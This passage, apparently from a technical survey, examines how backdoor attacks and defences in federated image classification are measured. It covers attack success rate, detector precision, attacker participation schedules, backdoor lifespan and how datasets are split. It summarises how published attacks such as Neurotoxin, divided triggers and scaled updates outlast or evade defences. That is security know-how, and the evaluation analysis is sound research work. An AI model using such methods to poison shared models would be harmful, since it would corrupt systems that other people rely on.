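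Small differences in the table are not reliable. Dao and colleagues also tested a version of Multi-Krum that is given the number of malicious updates in each round and removes exactly that many. Without an attack it removes nothing and is the same as FedAvg, yet its accuracy was 72.5%, 2.3 points below FedAvg's. Discarding updates can't explain this gap, so it must come from chance or from some other difference between the runs. Norm clipping's loss of 1.5 points is smaller than this gap.

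A defence may also lose much more clean accuracy in one experiment than in another. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (Fang and Chen, 2023) reports no-attack accuracies for a plain convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with 20 clients and a more even data split (alpha of 1). RLR reached 65.6%, against 71.7% for FedAvg, a loss of about six points compared with 47 in Dao and colleagues' test. The order of the defences changed as well. DeepSight, which inspects updates and rejects suspicious ones, did slightly worse than RLR in Fang and Chen's test, at 64.3%, but scored 73.7% in Dao and colleagues' test. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference was responsible.

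Dao and colleagues trained these models from scratch, and a rule that slows learning does much less harm to a finished model, which has little left to learn. Their attack experiments started from a finished model, which they trained for another 300 rounds with the defence before the attack began. FoolsGold's ASR of 86.5% may therefore come from a model that still worked, even though FoolsGold could not have trained that model from scratch.

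### Reading the two numbers together

The table gives the clean accuracy and ASR for each defence. A good defence has high accuracy and a low ASR. One defence dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. Defences that no other dominates form the frontier, and only these are worth choosing between.

FedAvg, which has no defence, dominates four of the seven defences in the table (trimmed mean, RFA, median and FoolsGold), since each has lower accuracy and a higher ASR. Krum dominates RLR. That leaves FedAvg, norm clipping and Krum on the frontier. The accuracy and ASR come from different runs, so the pairs are approximate, and RLR in particular might do better if both numbers came from the same model. The four defences that FedAvg dominates would probably still be dominated, because their ASRs are higher than FedAvg's.

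Neither norm clipping nor Krum dominates the other. Norm clipping is 5.1 points more accurate, and Krum's ASR is 43.8 points lower. The choice depends on how common and how harmful attacks are. Let $q$ be the share of inputs that carry the trigger, and let a successful attack cost $k$ times as much as an ordinary mistake. The average cost per input is then

$$C = (1-q)(1-a) + q\,k\,\mathrm{ASR}$$

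Krum is the better choice when $qk/(1-q)$ exceeds $5.1/43.8$, or about 0.12. If one input in a thousand carries the trigger, a successful attack has to be at least 116 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake to justify Krum. That could be true of a system that approves payments, but probably not of one that sorts holiday photographs.

The frontier applies only to the attack tested. When Dao and colleagues had the malicious clients attack in a single round with scaled updates, the ASR was 75.8% with Krum and 0.0% with norm clipping, so norm clipping dominates Krum under that attack. A scaled update has a very large norm, so clipping removes most of its effect. Krum failed because the scaled updates were closer to one another than to the honest ones, and it chose from among them.

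Most defences also have an adjustable strength, and each setting gives a different pair of clean accuracy and ASR. Qin and colleagues' clipping thresholds of 1 and 0.5 give two points on one curve, and their three noise levels give points on another. The fair way to compare two such defences is to adjust them to the same clean accuracy and then compare their ASRs. If researchers test several strengths of their own defence but only one of a competitor's, the competitor's may do worse only because its setting was poor.

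### Unbalanced classes

Clean accuracy is an average over test images, so common classes count for more than rare ones. If class $c$ makes up a share $\pi_c$ of the test set and the model classifies a share $a_c$ of it correctly, then

$$a = \sum_c \pi_c\, a_c$$

Mean per-class accuracy gives every class the same weight. It equals overall accuracy on the balanced CIFAR-10 test set, but the two can differ widely when some classes are rare.

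Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, removed 90% of the CIFAR-10 images from every class except one. They then trained a model with the trimmed-mean defence, first without an attack and then with an untargeted attack.

| Data | Measure | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Overall accuracy | 70.8% | 42.7% |
| Unbalanced | Overall accuracy | 68% | 48% |
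| Unbalanced | Mean per-class accuracy | 52% | 27% |

Overall accuracy hardly fell when most of the data was removed, and the attack reduced it less than it had on the balanced data, because the one class that kept all its images made up about half of the test set. The model classified 86.2% of that class correctly without the attack and 64.3% with it. The other nine classes averaged only about 48% before the attack.

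A backdoor can do hidden damage in the same way. If an attack made the unbalanced model fail on every ordinary image of one rare class, overall accuracy would fall by about 2.5 points, hardly more than the unexplained gap between FedAvg and Multi-Krum. This is a realistic concern for edge-case triggers. An attacker who teaches a FEMNIST model to classify unusual 7s as 1s may also damage its accuracy on ordinary 7s, which are a small fraction of a test set with 62 classes. That damage would show in the accuracy for 7s but might not be noticeable in overall accuracy. Overall accuracy can also hide differences between clients, and Khan and colleagues recommend reporting each client's accuracy separately.

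### Precision, recall and false positives

Some defences try to reject malicious updates before averaging. Papers on these defences can also report how often the server's decisions were right. Precision is the share of rejected updates that were malicious. Recall is the share of malicious updates that the server rejected, which is the detection rate given earlier for BackdoorIndicator. The false positive rate is the share of honest updates that the server rejected. Dao and colleagues measure precision and recall in rounds with at least one malicious client, and false positives in rounds with none.

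These measures can explain an ASR that would otherwise be misleading. BackdoorIndicator held the divided trigger to an ASR of 2.1% with perfect recall, but its precision was only 13.7%. In rounds with an attacker, about 15% of the clients are malicious on average, so a server that rejected every update would do at least as well, with a recall of 100% and a precision of about 15%. In rounds without an attacker, BackdoorIndicator rejected 99.1% of the honest updates, so it stopped the backdoor by stopping nearly all training. The ASR of 100% for IBA, the attack with generated triggers, is more striking because the global model can hardly have changed during the attack.

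Clean accuracy would have given some warning about BackdoorIndicator, which reached 61.3% without an attack, but almost none about FLAME, which rejects updates that differ from the main group. FLAME's accuracy was 72.6%, about the same as Multi-Krum's, although it rejected 39.3% of honest updates in rounds without an attacker. In the fixed-pattern attack, it had a recall of 11.5% and a precision of 4.1%, which implies that it rejected nearly half of the honest updates in those rounds. This raised the malicious share of updates from about 15% to about 23%, which probably explains why the ASR was 84.2% with FLAME and only 58.2% with no defence.

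Precision also depends on the proportion of clients that are malicious. A detector that catches 90% of malicious updates and wrongly rejects 5% of honest ones has a precision of 67% if 10% of updates are malicious, but only 15% if 1% are. Precision is therefore not comparable between experiments with different proportions of malicious clients, even if the detector has the same detection and false rejection rates in both.

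A low false positive rate doesn't show that a detector is good unless its recall is also known. Khan and colleagues tested FLDetector, which looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent from round to round, against an untargeted attack. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST it made no mistakes. On FEMNIST it rejected no honest clients, but it missed every malicious one. A test of its clean accuracy without an attack would have shown no loss of accuracy, because a detector that never rejects any clients leaves FedAvg unchanged.

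## How often the attacker takes part and which rounds are reported

ASR usually rises while malicious clients send poisoned updates and falls when only honest clients take part. The ASR in a results table therefore depends on how often the attacker takes part and which rounds the experimenter counts, and papers differ on both.

### Single-shot, fixed-frequency and multi-shot attacks

Dao and colleagues describe three attack schedules used in earlier work. In a single-shot attack, a malicious client takes part in one round and scales up its update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this kind of attack, as did later work on 3DFed, an attack designed to evade several defences. In a fixed-frequency attack, a malicious client takes part in every $f$-th round. Wang and colleagues used this schedule, as did the experiments on IBA. In a multi-shot attack, malicious clients take part repeatedly throughout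 an attack window. The Neurotoxin tests used this schedule, as did one set of tests by Xie and colleagues, who also ran single-shot tests.

The term "single-shot" can cover quite different attacks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Threats*, use it because each malicious client sends only one poisoned update, but their tests have 14 such clients. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed only one update from one client. In the single-shot tests by Dao and colleagues, all the malicious clients take part in only one round, apparently the same one.

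An attacker with a fixed frequency takes part roughly as often as a small attacker would under random selection, but at regular intervals. Wang and colleagues had 200 clients and drew ten per round, so each client would take part once every 20 rounds on average if chosen at random. Their attack every tenth round therefore corresponds to two malicious clients. If the server had drawn those two at random, about one gap in eight between attacks would have lasted more than 20 rounds, leaving more time for honest training to weaken the backdoor.

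The most important detail of a multi-shot test is whether the attackers are guaranteed a place, as they were in Xie and colleagues' tests. Liu and colleagues object that real servers select clients at random and that the attacker can't change this. They chose single-shot attacks as more realistic, since an attacker who controls one client in 100 waits only ten rounds on average to be selected. But single-shot attacks rely on scaling, which makes the update stand out, so they also depend on a questionable assumption.

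Dao and colleagues kept the multi-shot attack but let the server draw clients at random. Subramanian and colleagues still guarantee malicious clients a place in each round, fixing their number at one, three or four of the ten clients, depending on the attack. Random selection would give an average of three only if 30 of their 100 clients were malicious.

### What random selection gives the attacker

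Suppose the server draws $K$ different clients from a total of $N$, of which $M$ are malicious. The probability that a round includes at least one malicious client is

$$p = 1 - \binom{N-M}{K}\Big/\binom{N}{K}$$

If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws 10 clients at random each round, the probability $p$ of drawing at least one malicious client in a round is 67%. The server makes a new draw every round, so the probability of drawing at least one in each of five given rounds is $p^5$, or about 13%.

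Chen and colleagues consider the same 100 clients and put the chance of a five-round attack at 0.001%, which they call almost impossible. Their figure is $0.1^5$, the chance that the server draws one particular client in five consecutive rounds. It is correct if the attacker controls one client, but more than 13,000 times too low if the attacker controls ten and needs the server to draw only one of them each round.

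| Malicious clients among 100 | Average number per round | Rounds with at least one | Chance of at least one in each of five given rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 19% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 42% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 1 | 67% | 13% |
| 20 | 2 | 90% | 61% |

These probabilities are for five rounds chosen in advance, and an attacker who can wait has better odds. With ten malicious clients, it takes about 19 rounds on average to get five attacked rounds in a row, so a 300-round attack window will almost certainly contain such a run. With a single malicious client, the average wait is about 111,000 rounds.

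It is much harder to get several attackers into the same round. With ten malicious clients among 100, four or more of them meet in fewer than 1% of rounds. Chen and colleagues calculate that an attacker who wants at least four in 99% of rounds must control 71 of the 100 clients. (The exact number is 69 if the server never draws the same client twice in a round, but the conclusion is the same.)

How often attackers take part depends on the total number of clients and the number drawn per round, as well as the percentage that are malicious. In their FEMNIST experiments, Dao and colleagues draw 30 of 3,550 clients per round. With 10% of clients malicious, only about 4% of rounds have no attacker, compared with 33% in their CIFAR-10 experiments. But each malicious client takes part only two or three times in 300 rounds, compared with about 30 times on CIFAR-10. An attack that relies on information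 a client saved from its earlier rounds would therefore have much less of it on FEMNIST.

Chance matters more when the attacker controls few clients. In *DOPA*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2025) test an attack by one client over 50 rounds, with ten of 100 clients drawn each round. They expect the server to draw the malicious client five times, but under the binomial distribution it would take part at most twice in 11% of runs and at least eight times in 12%. Two runs with identical settings could easily differ fourfold in the number of poisoned updates, so results for a single malicious client need averaging over several runs. With ten malicious clients and 300 rounds, as in the tests by Dao and colleagues, the number of poisoned updates is about 300, with a standard deviation of only 16.

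A working attack can look useless if the attacker has too few chances to take part. Qin, Huang and colleagues tested Neurotoxin against plain FedAvg on CIFAR-10 and obtained an ASR of 63.5% with ten malicious clients but only 0.76% with one, a rate that a model without a backdoor could also reach. They add that a longer attack window gave results similar to those in the original Neurotoxin paper.

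In *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022) tested the same attacks with the attacker taking part in consecutive rounds and in random ones. Their baseline is a scaled update in the style of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, limited to the length that the server accepts. Their own attack, Anticipate, also simulates how honest clients will change the model over the next few rounds. The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10, averaged over the rounds after the last attack and over five runs.

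| Data | Attack | Consecutive rounds | Random rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-IID | Baseline | 63.7% | 47.6% |
| Non-IID | Anticipate | 68.0% | 73.8% |
| IID | Baseline | 71.0% | 59.4% |
| IID | Anticipate | 77.8% | 80.6% |

On non-IID data, Anticipate's advantage was about 4 points when the attacker took part in consecutive rounds and 26 points when it took part in random ones. An attacker in consecutive rounds can repair any damage in the next round, so a test with only consecutive rounds would have suggested that planning for honest updates hardly helps.

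Comparisons between the two schedules are less certain than comparisons between the attacks. In the random test, the attacker took part in 100 of the first 500 rounds, roughly as many as two malicious clients among 100 would. For the consecutive test, Wen and colleagues report 30 attacked rounds in one place and 100 in another. The baseline's lower scores under random selection may therefore have more than one cause.

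### The dispute over divided triggers

Xie and colleagues found their divided trigger stronger than a complete one, but Dao and colleagues found the opposite under random selection. On CIFAR-10 with plain FedAvg, the divided trigger averaged an ASR of 37.8% over the last 30 attack rounds, compared with 58.2% for a complete pattern with the same number of pixels. The complete pattern's ASR was above 50% for 263 rounds after the attack, while the divided trigger's never reached 50%.

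Dao and colleagues attribute the reversal to when the attackers take part. If all the attackers take part together, as in Xie and colleagues' experiments, the average update in each attacked round includes a contribution from every piece of the trigger. Random selection spreads the pieces over different rounds, so honest clients can partly undo one piece before the next arrives. When Dao and colleagues had the attackers take part together again, the divided trigger's ASR and durability both increased. They give no figures for this test and do not report whether the divided trigger then outperformed the complete one.

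Participation probably doesn't fully explain why the divided trigger was weaker, because it was also weaker in the single-shot tests, where the attackers seem to have taken part together.

The comparisons also differ in the number of attackers. Xie and colleagues compared an attack by four clients with an attack by one, whereas Dao and colleagues used the same ten malicious clients for both attacks. In Dao and colleagues' comparison, each malicious client trained on the whole pattern in one attack and on only a piece of it in the other.

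The two results are therefore compatible. Four attackers who are guaranteed to take part can beat one, while ten attackers drawn at random do better if they all use the complete pattern. Isolating the effect of participation would require running both attacks under both schedules, with the same number of attackers and poisoned updates in every run.

### Reducing a curve to one number

Let $s_r$ be the ASR after round $r$, and let $T$ be the last round of the attack window. The simplest summary is the ASR in the final round. Three others are

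$$\text{late mean} = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{r=T-t+1}^{T} s_r \qquad \text{peak} = \max_r s_r \qquad \text{lifespan} = \#\{\,r > T : s_r > 50\%\,\}$$

The late mean is the average over the last $t$ rounds, where $t$ varies between papers. In some papers, the attack continues until training ends.

The final round's ASR is easy to report but depends heavily on which clients were drawn in the last few rounds. With ten malicious clients among 100, there is a one-in-three chance that the final round has no attacker. The final result can be unrepresentative even when every round includes attackers. When Subramanian and colleagues put five attackers into every round, the ASR against their defence was 8.15%, but it was 14.32% in the final round.

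Averaging over late rounds reduces this noise and leaves out the early rounds, when the backdoor is still forming. The average must cover enough rounds to include a typical number of attacks. The attacker takes part in about 20 of 30 rounds if ten of 100 clients are malicious, but in only about three if one is.

Qin, Huang and colleagues average over rounds 51 to 60, just after their attack window closes, so their figure includes some forgetting of the backdoor. The amount depends on when their single malicious client last happened to take part. There is a 35% chance that it took no part in the last ten rounds of the window, in which case the backdoor had already been fading for ten rounds before measurement began.

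The peak ASR tends to rise with the number of rounds, even if the attack gets no stronger. Suppose each round's ASR is drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of 20 rounds will average about 59%, and the highest of 300 about 69%. In practice, rounds aren't independent, since each starts from the previous global model, so the effect is smaller. Still, a peak over a whole run isn't comparable with one over the last 20 rounds.

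Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FedBAP*, report both the mean and the best ASR over the last 20 rounds, and the two can differ widely. When they tested Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10 against an attack that poisons selected layers of the network, the mean was 20.53% and the best was 87.11%, so the other 19 rounds must have averaged about 17%. Judged by the mean, the defence blocked most of the attack, but anyone who deployed the model from the worst round would have had a backdoor that worked almost nine times in ten.

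Some of the other best scores in the same table are unreliable. With the defence FLTrust on CIFAR-100, the best ASR against a fixed pattern is 48.01% and the mean is 64.38%, but a mean cannot be higher than the best score. The clean accuracy in that test is also 48.01%, so the best ASR is probably a copying error. Three other best scores also match the clean accuracy to two decimal places.

Recent papers summarise the curve in these ways:

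| Paper | How attackers take part | Rounds counted | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dao and colleagues | Random draws, 10% malicious | Last 30 of 300 attack rounds; all rounds for the peak; 300 later rounds for lifespan | Mean, peak, lifespan |
| Yan and colleagues | Random draws, 10% malicious | Last 20 of 200 | Mean, best |
| Qin, Huang and colleagues | Random draws, one malicious client | Rounds 51 to 60, after a 50-round attack | Mean |
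| Subramanian and colleagues | Fixed number in each round | Last 100 of 200 | Mean, standard deviation |
| Chen and colleagues | Random draws, 1–10% malicious | Last tenth of training (50 or 200 rounds) | Mean, standard deviation |
| Liu and colleagues | One update from each malicious client | A set number of rounds after the attack | ASR in that round |
| Wen and colleagues | Consecutive or random rounds | All rounds after the first attack, and all after the last | Two means |

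The choice of summary can reverse the ranking of defences. The following results from Dao and colleagues are for the fixed-pattern attack on CIFAR-10.

| Server's rule | Mean of last 30 attack rounds | Peak | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.2% | 70.5% | 263 rounds |
| Median | 59.5% | 90.9% | 6 rounds |
| Robust Learning Rate (RLR) | 11.3% | 100.0% | 97 rounds |

RLR has the best late mean of the three rules but the worst peak. Median has about as bad a late mean as FedAvg and a considerably worse peak, but under Median the backdoor almost disappears within a few rounds after the attack ends. A paper that reported only one of these columns could recommend any of the three rules, including undefended FedAvg, depending on the column.

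The right summary depends on what the reader wants to know. If the operator might deploy the model from any late round, the late mean estimates how often the trigger will work. The peak matters more if the attacker can exploit the model during training, because every client in a round receives the current global model and an attacker can test the trigger on it. Lifespan matters if the attacker loses access, for example because the server bans its clients, but an attacker who keeps its clients has no reason to stop after 300 rounds.

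Lifespan also has technical problems. RLR's lifespan of 97 rounds is hard to reconcile with its late mean of 11.3%, since the ASR must have spent much of its time above 50% after the poisoning stopped. The model may instead have collapsed, as RLR's edge-case results also suggested. Dao and colleagues define lifespan as the number of rounds for which the ASR "remains above" 50%, which suggests an unbroken run from the end of the attack, but RLR's result looks more like a count of all later rounds above 50%.

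Lifespan also depends on the threshold. With plain FedAvg on CIFAR-10, the edge-case attack had a late mean ASR of 46.6%, a peak of 50.5% and a lifespan of zero. Its lifespan would have been zero even if the ASR had stayed at 46% indefinitely, because 46% is below the threshold. Dao and colleagues conclude that edge-case backdoors generally last longer than fixed patterns, but lifespan cannot support that conclusion on CIFAR-10, where the fixed pattern has a lifespan of 263. The number of rounds until the ASR falls to half its level at the end of the attack would be a fairer comparison.

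Several attacks have a reported lifespan of 299 rounds because the test ended after 300. Their backdoors lasted at least that long, but they might have faded in round 310 or survived for thousands of rounds.

### The server's learning rate

Some differences in how long backdoors last may come from the server's learning rate, $\eta$. Dao and colleagues varied it in a test of the fixed-pattern attack with FedAvg. At a higher rate, each update changed the model more, so poisoned updates raised the ASR faster and further during the attack, and honest updates removed the backdoor faster afterwards. At a rate of 0.1, the backdoor formed slowly but lasted longer.

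A simple model explains the pattern. Suppose that one honest round at a rate of 1 removes a share $c$ of the backdoor's strength, and that at other rates the share is proportional to $\eta$. The share left after $k$ honest rounds is then

$$(1 - \eta c)^k$$

If $c$ is 5%, the backdoor loses half its strength after about 14 rounds when $\eta$ is 1 and after about 138 rounds when $\eta$ is 0.1. ASR isn't proportional to this strength, since a weakened backdoor may still make the model put most images in the target class. But the calculation gives an idea of how much a tenfold difference in $\eta$ could change the backdoor's lifespan.

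The server learning rate may also help to explain why Median had a higher peak than FedAvg and a much shorter lifespan, since a higher rate would produce both. Dao and colleagues set the rate to 0.1 for all defences that involve one. If Median had no such setting and took full steps, part of the difference in the table would come from the step size. Running every rule with the same effective step would settle whether it does.

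A low rate gives little protection against a single-shot attack, because the attacker can scale up its update enough to compensate. It also helps the backdoor last, because the honest updates that follow are still small. Dao and colleagues recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise between resisting the attack and recovering from it. They base this on one kind of attack, a fixed pattern with FedAvg, and the best range could well be different for others.

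### How durability came to be measured

Bagdasaryan and colleagues plotted how their backdoor declined, and later attacks were designed mainly to last. Neurotoxin (2022) concentrates the malicious changes in parameters that honest clients rarely alter. Chameleon (2023) trains the model to represent images with the trigger in a way that honest training is less likely to disturb. Dao and colleagues took their 50% threshold for lifespan from the work on Neurotoxin, Chameleon and A3FL.

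Their own tests of Neurotoxin and Chameleon suggest why backdoors last longer when malicious clients share training data, as they did in the original experiments. If each malicious client has its own data, each finds a different set of rarely altered parameters. Their combined changes then cover more of the network and overlap more with the honest clients' changes, so the backdoor disappears sooner. Tests with shared data may therefore overestimate how long a backdoor lasts when an attacker has taken over unrelated devices, though such an attacker could presumably copy one data set to all of them.

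Neurotoxin also depends on the attacker's participation, because it finds the rarely altered parameters from the previous round's honest update, which a client drawn at random will usually not have seen. Wen and colleagues estimated these parameters from the attacker's own clean data instead. Their backdoor lasted longer than the baseline's but took many more rounds to form. An attacker does not know when training will end, and a slow backdoor may not form in time, so they report an average from the first attack onwards as well as one from the last attack.

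Liu and colleagues measure durability by reporting the ASR a set number of rounds after the attack is complete, which they call ASR-$t$, and they use no threshold. Their attack gives different malicious clients different combinations of trigger pieces. After 120 rounds, its ASR was higher than the baseline's by 34.9 points on MNIST, 8.8 on CIFAR-10 and 56.8 on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs.

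ASR-$t$ avoids the sudden jump at 50%, but it mixes a backdoor's initial strength with its rate of decline. If two attacks both score 60% after 120 rounds, one may have fallen from 100% and the other from 65%. Only the ASR at the end of the attack shows which backdoor declined more slowly. The choice of $t$ can also change which attack ranks higher, since one may be ahead after 20 rounds and behind after 200.

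Some recent tests run for much longer. Qin, Huang and colleagues followed their attack for 2,000 rounds after a 50-round attack window. The ASR stayed close to 100% throughout against the defences FoolsGold and RFA, and the attack remained effective for up to 1,200 rounds against trimmed mean. However, their trigger is optimised, so part of that ASR may come from the pattern itself.

### Instability from round to round

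A late mean of 50% can come from an ASR that stays near 50% or from one that alternates between 0% and 100%. Chen and colleagues therefore report the variation in ASR over the last tenth of training as well as the mean. They call this number a variance, but their formula takes the square root, so it is a standard deviation:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{r \in L}(s_r - \bar{s})^2}$$

Here $L$ is again the set of rounds in the last tenth, and $\bar{s}$ is the mean ASR over them.

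One study compared attacks under "ideal" and "practical" conditions on six datasets. Under ideal conditions, several attacks came close to the maximum attack success rate (ASR) on many datasets, and the results varied comparatively little. Under practical conditions, even attacks with a high mean ASR could fluctuate widely, especially on CIFAR-10, FEMNIST and the shopping and hospital records. On the hospital records, the divided-trigger attack, Neurotoxin and model replacement (the scaled attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues) all had a low mean ASR regardless of the share of malicious clients. Practical conditions did not remove the threat, since several attacks still reached a high mean ASR on CIFAR-10 and two text datasets.

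Chen and colleagues tested shares of malicious clients of 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 10%, and under practical conditions the ASR often fell as the share increased. They take this as a sign that a larger attacker isn't reliably stronger, but random client selection could produce some of the same variation. On the text and tabular datasets, the last tenth of training is 50 rounds, in which a single malicious client takes part about five times. Unless each point is an average over several runs, an attack with 3% of clients could score lower than one with 1% because its clients were selected fewer times near the end.

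Chen and colleagues conclude that idealised tests overstate the risk and name random participation as one reason. Their comparison can't show how much of the difference random participation explains, because the practical conditions also include unevenly divided data, clients that do different amounts of training and clients that fail to upload their updates. A test of participation alone would hold these constant and change only how the server selects malicious clients.

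Instability also appears in experiments with a fixed number of attackers per round. Subramanian and colleagues tested the defence FLAME against the 3DFed attack, with three attackers in every round. Over the last 100 rounds, the ASR averaged 85.34%, with a standard deviation of 21.22 points. Since the ASR can't exceed 100%, most of that variation must come from deep drops. Clean accuracy varied almost as much, with a mean of 87.55% and a standard deviation of 19.44 points. The whole model was apparently unstable, so a low ASR in some of those rounds may mean only that the model had temporarily stopped working.

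These standard deviations measure variation within one run, not how much the mean would change if the experimenter repeated the run with different random draws. Dividing them by the square root of 100 would not give that figure either, because neighbouring rounds share most of their model. An attack can have a steady ASR of 90% in one run and 30% in the next. Detecting this difference requires repeated runs, so Wen and colleagues average over five.

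## The three datasets and how they are divided among clients

Results also depend on the images and on how the experimenter divides them among the clients. The three usual datasets differ in both respects.

| | MNIST | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Handwritten digits | Handwritten digits and letters | Photographs of animals and vehicles |
| Image size | 28×28, greyscale | 28×28, greyscale | 32×32, colour |
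| Classes | 10 | 62 | 10 |
| Images | 60,000 training, 10,000 test | 805,263 in the full version | 50,000 training, 10,000 test |
| Division among clients | Simulated | By writer | Simulated |
| Usual networks | LeNet or another small convolutional network | The same | ResNet-18, VGG or a small convolutional network |
| Typical federated accuracy | About 98% | About 75% | About 72–85% |

### Handwriting: MNIST and FEMNIST

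MNIST dates from 1998. Its digits come from a much larger collection by NIST, the US standards agency, which gathered handwriting from census employees and high-school students. In *EMNIST*, Cohen, Afshar and colleagues (2017) converted that whole collection to MNIST's format by shrinking the scans from 128×128 pixels to 28×28. The result has 814,255 characters in 62 classes: ten digits, 26 capitals and 26 lower-case letters.

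MNIST is an easy task. By 2017, several groups had passed 99.7% accuracy with centrally trained models, and Cohen and colleagues remark that at that level the correctness of the labels comes into question. Federated training lowers accuracy only slightly. Khan and colleagues reached 98% with it in 50 rounds.

FEMNIST is a federated version of EMNIST. In *LEAF*, Caldas, Duddu and colleagues (2018) grouped the characters by writer and made each writer a client. They wanted a public dataset with a natural division because they considered artificial divisions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 a poor model of real federated systems. Their version has 3,550 writers, with an average of 227 images each and a standard deviation of 89.

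The digits in MNIST and FEMNIST both come from the NIST handwriting collection, so the two datasets are not independent tests of an attack.

FEMNIST is much harder than MNIST, partly because many people write some capital and lower-case letters alike, such as O and o, so no model can reliably tell them apart. NIST suggests merging the two forms of 15 letters, which would leave 47 classes, but FEMNIST keeps all 62. Caldas and colleagues reached 74.7% accuracy with FedAvg on writers not included in training, and 80.2% with Reptile, which adapts the model to each new writer.

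The classes are also unbalanced. Almost half of EMNIST's characters are digits, so an average digit has about 40,000 images and an average letter about 8,000. If the attack success rate includes images that already belong to the target class, a model with no backdoor scores about 5% when the target is a digit, compared with 1.6% if all classes were equally common. Qin and colleagues, for example, use the digit 1 as their target label on FEMNIST.

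### Several datasets called FEMNIST

Papers use the name FEMNIST for datasets of very different sizes.

| Version | Clients | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Caldas and colleagues, also used by Dao and colleagues | 3,550 | 805,263 |
| TensorFlow Federated, all characters | 3,400 | 671,585 training, 77,483 test |
| TensorFlow Federated, digits only | 3,383 | 341,873 training, 40,832 test |
| Khan and colleagues | 300, drawn at random from 3,400 | Those clients' own images |
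| Qin and colleagues | 200 | 43,400 |
| Zawad and colleagues | 179 | 49,644 training, 4,964 test |

The two TensorFlow versions are part of a widely used software library, and their sizes come from the documentation page for *tff.simulation.datasets.emnist.load_data*, the function that downloads them. Khan and colleagues describe FEMNIST as having 3,400 clients and 671,585 images, which is the TensorFlow version without its test images. Their image count is about a sixth lower than the 805,263 in other papers, and the omitted test images account for more than half of the difference.

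The smaller versions also differ in how much data each client has. Qin and colleagues use three-fifths of their images for training, or about 130 per client. Zawad and colleagues have about 277 per client. *Cross-Silo Heterogeneous Model Federated Multitask Learning* (2022), which is not about backdoors, keeps the 100 writers with the most images, so its clients have more data than a typical writer.

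The number of clients matters most for attacks. One malicious client is 0.5% of the clients in a 200-client version of FEMNIST and 0.03% in the full dataset. If the server draws 10% of the clients each round, the malicious client takes part equally often in both, but alongside 19 honest clients per round in the smaller version and 354 in the full one. Attacks described as "one malicious client on FEMNIST" can therefore differ greatly in strength.

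TensorFlow splits each writer's images between the training and test sets, so a model has already seen every test writer's handwriting. The 74.7% from Caldas and colleagues is for new writers, which is presumably a harder test.

### Photographs: CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a labelled subset of a collection of 80 million tiny images from the web. Its creators, Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, paid students to check whether the images found with a search term showed the object. Each class has exactly 5,000 training and 1,000 test images, according to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. The larger collection is no longer available. It was retracted because of sensitive content, according to the UC Irvine ML Repository's *CIFAR-10* page.

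The CIFAR-10 classes do not overlap. "Automobile" includes saloon cars and SUVs, "truck" includes only big trucks, and pickup trucks are in neither. Some classes look more alike than others. Early classifiers often confused cats with dogs but seldom mistook animals for vehicles, although they labelled some birds as planes. The estimate that a clean model with 74% accuracy would have an ASR of about 2.9% assumed that its mistakes were spread evenly across the nine wrong classes. The true figure will depend on the target label, and is probably higher for "cat" than for "truck".

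For CIFAR-10, Krizhevsky lists a baseline of 89% accuracy from a centrally trained network. Federated results are lower, ranging from Fang and Chen's 71.7% to McMahan and colleagues' 85%. Qin and colleagues reached about 74.5% with a small convolutional network. A clean accuracy of 74% is therefore normal for a federated experiment on CIFAR-10, but would suggest a problem on MNIST.

### Splitting by writer

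FEMNIST needs no simulated split because each writer is a client. Qin and colleagues use it as an example of feature skew, where clients' images differ in style, and CIFAR-10 as an example of label skew, where clients hold the classes in different proportions. But FEMNIST also has some label skew. A writer with 227 images, half of them digits, has only two or three images of each letter on average and may have none of a rare one. Writers also have different numbers of images.

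### Dirichlet splits

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, experimenters usually divide the images with random shares from a Dirichlet distribution. A draw from this distribution is a set of $K$ shares that add up to 1, with probability density

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_K) \propto \prod_{k=1}^{K} x_k^{\alpha-1}$$

When alpha is large, the shares are nearly equal. When it is small, one or two shares make up most of the total.

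A program can use these shares in two ways. It can draw client shares for each class, which determine how the images of that class are spread over the $N$ clients:

$$(s_{c,1},\dots,s_{c,N}) \sim \mathrm{Dir}_N(\alpha), \qquad n_{i,c} = s_{c,i}\,n_c$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of images in class $c$, and $n_{i,c}$ is the number of them that client $i$ receives. Or it can draw class shares for each client, which determine the mix of the $C$ classes on that client:

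$$(p_{i,1},\dots,p_{i,C}) \sim \mathrm{Dir}_C(\alpha), \qquad n_{i,c} = p_{i,c}\,m$$

where $m$ is the number of images each client should have.

Suppose three clients are to share 100 cat images, 100 dog images and 100 frog images, and three draws give the shares (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The two methods divide the images differently even though they use the same shares.

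| Method | Client | Cats | Dogs | Frogs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client shares per class | A | 70 | 60 | 50 | 180 |
| | B | 20 | 10 | 40 | 70 |
| | C | 10 | 30 | 10 | 50 |
| Class shares per client | A | 70 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| | B | 60 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| | C | 50 | 40 | 10 | 100 |

The first method uses every image once but gives client A more than three times as many as client C. The second gives each client 100 images but requires 180 cat images when there are only 100. The program then has to reuse images, redraw the shares or fill the gap with other classes, and each of these changes the split again.

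With many clients, the two methods produce similar class mixes, and the main difference is in the amount of data per client. Under the first method, if all classes have $n_c$ images, the standard deviation of a client's total is

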